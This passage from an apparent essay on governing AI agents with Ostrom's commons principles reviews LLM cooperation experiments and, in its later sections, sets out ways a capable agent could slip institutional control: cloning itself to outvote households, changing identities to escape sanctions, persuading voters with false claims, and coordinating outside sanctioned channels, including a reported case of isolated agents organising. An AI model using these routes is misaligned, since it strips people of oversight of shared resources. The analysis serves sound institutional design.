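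The wording of the instructions mattered even more. Under severe scarcity, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. In an open network, each owner could write that sentence for its own agent. Telling agents that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut approval for removing another member by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the exiled agent would not survive cut it by only 10. Agents may therefore hold one another to a fair procedure they have read, even when no program enforces it.

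*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports more generally that changing a group's rules can change what the group does, even when its members' preferences and instructions stay the same. For Rehm's voters, the decisive rule was the one that determined what the ballot showed them.

### What the models may already have read

A model that restrains its catch may be repeating a lesson from its training data, because Hardin's essay, Ostrom's reply to it and the standard laboratory games are all famous. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to experiments that tell agents exactly how their actions determine their rewards, so they left their own agents to work out the rewards from experience. But their experiment is still set in a fishery, and a model could recognise the story without being told the payoffs.

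The benchmark against human behaviour gives the objection some support. Eight of 11 models made first-round contributions close to those of people, but their later rounds developed differently. A model would behave this way if it had learned the typical opening moves from published experiments but not the reactions that follow. Other explanations are possible, and familiarity clearly wasn't enough to keep many models from emptying the lake in GovSim.

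A better test is to change the game so that the familiar lesson, that cooperation is good, no longer holds. When contributions to the pool lost value, the groups that wrote their own rules adapted, which they couldn't have done by repeating that lesson. Restraint alone also couldn't save everyone in Rehm's smallest lake, where most groups failed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the parameters of their game and retold it as a story for two models, and found largely the same behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models were reciting answers to one wording.

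How much the objection matters depends on what the agents are used for. A researcher who uses them to learn about villages can't treat them as independent evidence for Ostrom's principles if the models learned the principles from her books. Someone running an electricity pool may not care where an agent's restraint comes from, as long as the agent still shows it in an unfamiliar shortage.

Experimenters can also write prompts that steer agents towards the behaviour under study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies of simulated societies for this problem, among others. Rehm's two sentences about duty and self-interest show how large the effect of such wording can be.

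### Older models and newer ones

The models in these experiments can be older than the papers' publication dates suggest. Faulkner and colleagues published in April 2026 but used GPT-4o, the best performer in GovSim two years earlier, along with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reasoning models that contributed little in the sanctions experiment were o1 and o3-mini, which the researchers ran in early 2025. Rehm used more recent models, but five of the eight were small versions.

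It is unclear whether newer models would do better or worse. In GovSim, models that were better at choosing a sustainable catch on their own also kept the resource going longer, which suggests that more capable models would do better. Reasoning made agents more selfish in the sanctions experiment, yet it helped groups survive in Rehm's smallest lake. The two games have different incentives. An agent that thinks carefully about one round of a public good game will see that it gains by contributing nothing, while one that thinks ahead about a shrinking lake will see that everyone may starve.

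Even models of the same period can react differently to the same institution. In Rehm's largest lake, the power to make laws helped groups using five of the eight models but harmed those using Mistral Small 4. An owner who replaces an agent's model may therefore change how well the pool's rules work, even if the rules stay the same.

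## Can participatory rules constrain a powerful automated agent?

Suppose one household on the street gives its agent a far more capable model than any of its neighbours' agents have. The new agent can run many copies of itself, argue well and find weaknesses in the battery's software. Applying Ostrom's principles to such an agent is meant to make it both limited and accountable by letting the people it affects make its rules, monitor whether it follows them and revise them. The agent is limited if it cannot take harmful actions or would not gain from them. It is accountable if others can find out what it did and hold it or its owner responsible.

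For this to work, five conditions must hold:

1. The agent's important actions have no effect unless the institution recognises them.
2. Others can observe its conduct.
3. Sanctions cost it something.
4. It can't control the vote.
5. It gains more by staying in the institution than by leaving.

A dictator who wanted to control the agent would also need most of these conditions. Participation determines whose purposes the control serves. It also adds a weakness, because an agent that gains control of the vote can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it.

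### Asking for electricity and taking it

Suppose a switch at the battery releases only the electricity that the head has allocated, and the ration is 15 units. An agent that demands 40 units gets 15, or nothing if the head suspends it, however capable it is. Without the switch, an agent with a live connection can draw 40 units whatever the head allocates, so suspending it only removes its power to demand an allocation, which it doesn't need.

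An agent needs others' recognition to cast a vote or hold an office, but not to copy a file or open a valve. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives the example of circuit breakers and position limits, which constrain trading algorithms once they cross a set threshold. An algorithm may act within milliseconds, but an exchange can refuse to execute its next order. Harré counts these limits as graduated sanctions, but they block the next trade instead of punishing the last one, so they work even on an algorithm that punishment wouldn't deter.

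Even when members use a lock to block a physical action, a capable agent may be able to break the lock's software or persuade someone to open it.

### Watching a very active agent

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and the monitor can examine 100 of them, chosen at random. Each violation then has a 1% chance of being discovered. If a violation gains the agent 5 units, the penalty must be at least 500 units to cancel the expected gain. If the institution can take no more than 200 units from the agent's owner, the monitor must examine at least 250 decisions a day to cancel it.

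Other AI systems could do much of this checking. If three monitors each miss 10% of violations, and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one violation in a thousand. If they are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10%. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that nominally separate agents can share systematic errors, and would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

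Monitors also have to know where to look, because agents can organise outside any sanctioned rules. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated organised on an improvised message board in July 2026. Publishing more information isn't always a remedy, since Törnberg notes that transparency can help agents coordinate without permission as well as help people hold them to account.

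### Penalties and new names

Harré shows how graduated sanctions could change an agent's incentives, using a prisoner's dilemma that counts years in jail. Two cooperators serve 1 year each, and two defectors serve 2. A lone defector goes free while the other player serves 3. Defecting therefore saves a player one year, whatever the other does. The institution adds a penalty of λ*k* years to each defection, where *k* is the player's count of past defections and λ sets the severity. With λ = 0.5, the penalties work like this:

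| Past defections | Penalty for the next one | Years saved by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An agent that keeps its name can save a total of 1.5 years by defecting before defection stops benefiting it. If it instead takes a new name after each defection, its count stays at zero, so it saves a full year every time. Harré expects forward-looking AI systems to avoid accumulating penalties, but they could also do this by changing names.

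Törnberg recognises that owners can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities. He therefore wants to hold identifiable people or organisations accountable, using records of what their agents did and which models they used. Offences would then count against the owner and carry over to any new agent.

If members can't identify owners, they could require a deposit and return it to anyone who leaves with a clean record. In this example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 1.5 years, the most an agent can gain under one name. Lenient first penalties make the necessary deposit larger, because an agent gets them again with every new name. A large deposit would also keep out honest newcomers who couldn't afford it.

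The heaviest sanction on Harré's list for AI systems is complete deactivation. Deactivation may protect the members, but it is a weak threat if the owner can start another copy or if the agent's decisions do not depend on whether it will keep running.

### How copies outvote everyone else

Suppose the capable agent's owner wants a rule that the other 23 houses oppose. If every member agent has one vote, the owner loses 23 to 1. It therefore registers copies, which qualify for membership because they have no past violations. The number of agents the owner needs depends on the majority required:

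| Majority required | Agents needed to pass a rule alone | Agents needed to block a rule the other 23 want |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 24 | 23 |
| Two-thirds | 46 | 12 |
| Nine-tenths | 207 | 3 |

Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for copies of an agent to pass a rule but easier for them to block one. If every agent gets an equal ration, copies also increase their owner's share of the electricity. If the pool holds 60 units, the owner's 24 agents get about 31 and the other 23 houses share the rest.

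The obvious response is to check identities. The street could tie each vote to a house's grid connection, which is hard to copy, but it would also need to count owners, because the landlord with nine houses would otherwise get nine votes. An open internet network has no grid connection to check. According to *Governance by Design*, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12% were active during one study. A ballot open to every registered agent would have given most of the votes to inactive accounts.

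Such a network would have to verify people or companies, and whoever did the verifying would become a powerful gatekeeper. Owners could still gain extra votes by setting up companies or paying people for the use of their identities. If each extra identity cost £100, the 23 additional votes would cost £2,300, which is cheap if the ballot decides something valuable.

Weighted votes avoid the need to identify anyone. If votes are proportional to deposits, an owner with 100 units has 100 votes whether it runs one agent or a hundred. A designer who didn't want the rich to dominate might use the square root of the deposit, so that 100 units bring only 10 votes. But the owner could then divide its deposit among 100 agents, each with 1 unit and one vote, and have 100 votes again. For splitting never to pay, the number of votes *w* must satisfy this condition for any two deposits *x* and *y*:

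```
w(x + y)  ≥  w(x) + w(y)
```

If owners are to gain nothing by splitting a deposit among copies of an agent, an owner with twice the deposit must have at least twice the votes. A network that can't verify identities therefore has to choose between equal votes, which an owner can capture by running copies, and votes that grow at least in proportion to wealth, which a rich owner can buy. Equal participation depends on identity checks, even though they are imperfect.

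Identity checks wouldn't help if 20 of the 24 households let the same company's model vote for them, because one update could change all 20 votes. The households could avoid this by voting in person on the most important rules, so that the capable agent would have to persuade them.

### Persuading the people who vote

AI systems are already very good at persuasion, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions and could earn cash bonuses.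 In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Suppose these rates held on the street, where 8 households support a proposal and 16 oppose it. A human who talked to all 16 opponents would convert four or five, enough for a tie or a narrow win. An AI system would convert about eight, and the proposal would pass 16 to 8. The real effect could be smaller, since people may hold firmer views about their own electricity than about a survey question, and some participants might have changed their answers anyway.

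The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The street could impose similar limits on discussion before a ballot. But the AI still matched champion debaters under those limits, and copies of it could talk to every household at once.

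Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. Voters probably wouldn't catch the agent's false claims, so somebody would have to check its claims before the vote.

After five to ten months, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The street could therefore require a second ballot some months after the first before an important rule became permanent. This would give opinions time to settle, though the agent could repeat its conversations just before the second vote.

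Giving every household its own persuasive assistant might balance the arguments, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying such systems could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### When leaving is cheap

Suppose membership gives the agent 15 units per round, and it could buy 12 units per round elsewhere. With 20 rounds left, the head suspends it for five, during which it gets nothing. Staying would give it 15 × 15 = 225 units and leaving would give it 20 × 12 = 240, so it will leave. Any suspension longer than four rounds would also make it leave.

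The same suspension rule binds the weakest members most and the powerful agent least. The family that depends on the pool for its ventilator has no other supply and would have to accept a suspension of any length. If the agent's owner also supplies 40% of the pool's electricity, the other members may waive the agent's suspension rather than lose that supply.

An agent that leaves the pool may still affect the street, for example by overloading the local transformer. Only an outside authority could then restrain it, such as a district that controls grid connections or a court that holds owners liable. Ostrom's eighth principle allows for such an authority, but relying on one would take away some of the self-government that her seventh protects.

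### Agents' participation and people's

In the institutions that Pitt and colleagues modelled, the voters are agents. *AgentCity* points out that earlier systems for governing groups of AI agents assume a single owner, who can impose rules at will. Voting may help such an owner organise its software, but it doesn't constrain the owner. If the agents have several owners, the agents' votes can restrain each owner on behalf of the others, but people who own no agent still have no say.

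Harré's version of the third principle gives a say to people affected by an AI system's outputs. One of his examples is a scheduling algorithm at Amazon, designed without the workers' participation, that gave them shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy, but by his account they led to absences, safety incidents and protests, and the company eventually abandoned the system. A vote among scheduling algorithms wouldn't have helped, because it was the workers who knew how the schedules affected them.

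Törnberg proposes that people keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, while agents choose the means. Purposes can be hard to separate from means. If people ask for fair shares of electricity but let the agents set the weights for need and contribution, the agents largely decide what counts as fair.

A model can also take part in writing its own rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Authorship doesn't amount to a vote, and a model's approval of such a document is weak evidence of consent, since its developer can train it to approve. The model's comments may still help people find unclear passages.

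### Public input into a model's rules

Developers can ask the public to help write the rules they train into a model. In an early attempt from 2023, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. The researchers sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed:

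```
score  =  share of group A that agrees  ×  share of group B that agrees
```

They used the highest-scoring statements to train a model, and trained a second in the same way on Anthropic's own principles, which covered about half the same ideas. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, and the two did equally well in language and mathematics.

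*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority", but under the scoring method, majority support was not enough for a statement to pass. Group A contained about 65% of the participants. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B accepted a statement, it would have 83% support overall but score only 0.57, below the cut-off of about 0.72. The method gives much less protection to a minority that doesn't form a group of its own. If 5% of all participants, every one of them in group A, rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, it would still score 0.92.

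The researchers made several decisions that affected the result. They chose the cut-off so that the public's list had as many ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because their chatbot couldn't do so. An agent with email access could, so today the public might reasonably want a vote on that proposal.

OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible responses to sensitive prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to address the disagreements, and an internal review adopted some and deferred or rejected others. The company didn't check the final proposals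 with the participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

These exercises differ from a vote among the members of an electronic institution:

| | Pitt's electronic institution | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Member agents | American adults | People in 19 countries |
| Who writes the options | The designer | Participants and researchers | Researchers and a reasoning model |
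| What decides the result | The members' vote | A score, with a cut-off set by researchers | The company's internal review |
| What a new rule changes | Which acts have an effect | How the model tends to behave | The document that guides the model's behaviour |

In Ostrom's terms, the public has some influence over operational rules, while OpenAI keeps control of the collective-choice and constitutional rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a similar ranking in Claude's constitution, which puts Anthropic's instructions first, then those of businesses that deploy the model, then those of users.

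Unlike an institution's rules, rules that developers train into a model go wherever the model goes, so they can restrain an agent with a live connection to the battery. But training makes the model more likely to follow the rules without guaranteeing that it will, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely their model followed its principles. Cautious residents would use both kinds of rules, and would rely more on the switch at the battery than on the agent's training.

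### Proposals that apply Ostrom to AI agents

Harré translates all eight of Ostrom's principles for AI systems and adds three, on transparency, aligning systems with the whole institution's objectives, and controlled experiments. He argues that good rules can spread through competition, because organisations that use them will do better. In his model, a set of rules spreads if its fitness (its benefit to the organisation minus its cost) is above average.

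Competition between firms could also spread bad rules. Suppose one firm monitors its agents at a cost of 2 and produces a benefit of 10, so its fitness is 8. Another doesn't monitor and produces a benefit of 9, so its fitness is 9. The second firm's rules will spread even if its agents do 5 units of damage to neighbours, because fitness doesn't include that damage. Competition would favour restraint only if somebody made the firm pay for it.

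*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) has each agent score its possible actions by how well they comply with Ostrom's eight principles, minus the expected sanctions. This may be useful in a simulation, but in an open network an agent's owner could set the weight on compliance to zero. Many of the principles also describe institutions instead of individual actions, so an agent can keep to its ration but can't give its institution several layers.

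Ruan's *Governance by Design* assesses OpenClaw, a network of independently run AI agents, against a list of 64 social functions and finds evidence for at most 19% of them. That figure depends on which functions are listed, and the network may not need every missing one. Ruan also concedes that deceptive agents will try to get around institutions, so enforcement can't rely on their goodwill.

There is some evidence that enforcement works on language models in a simple setting. *AgentCity* cites a study by Dante (2025) that used five agents to repeat one of Ostrom's experiments. The agents achieved full efficiency when they could make agreements and impose sanctions, but failed when they could only talk. But all five had the same owner, so the study doesn't show how agents with competing owners would behave.

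Törnberg wants to test such rules on groups of agents that differ only in their institutions. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents with a public log and a constitution that software can read. He proposes that operators should earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' work, but warns that they might write superficial reviews or collude. He reports no results from the journal yet. Such experiments could show which rules agents obey, but he acknowledges that they can't determine whether the objectives behind those rules are legitimate.
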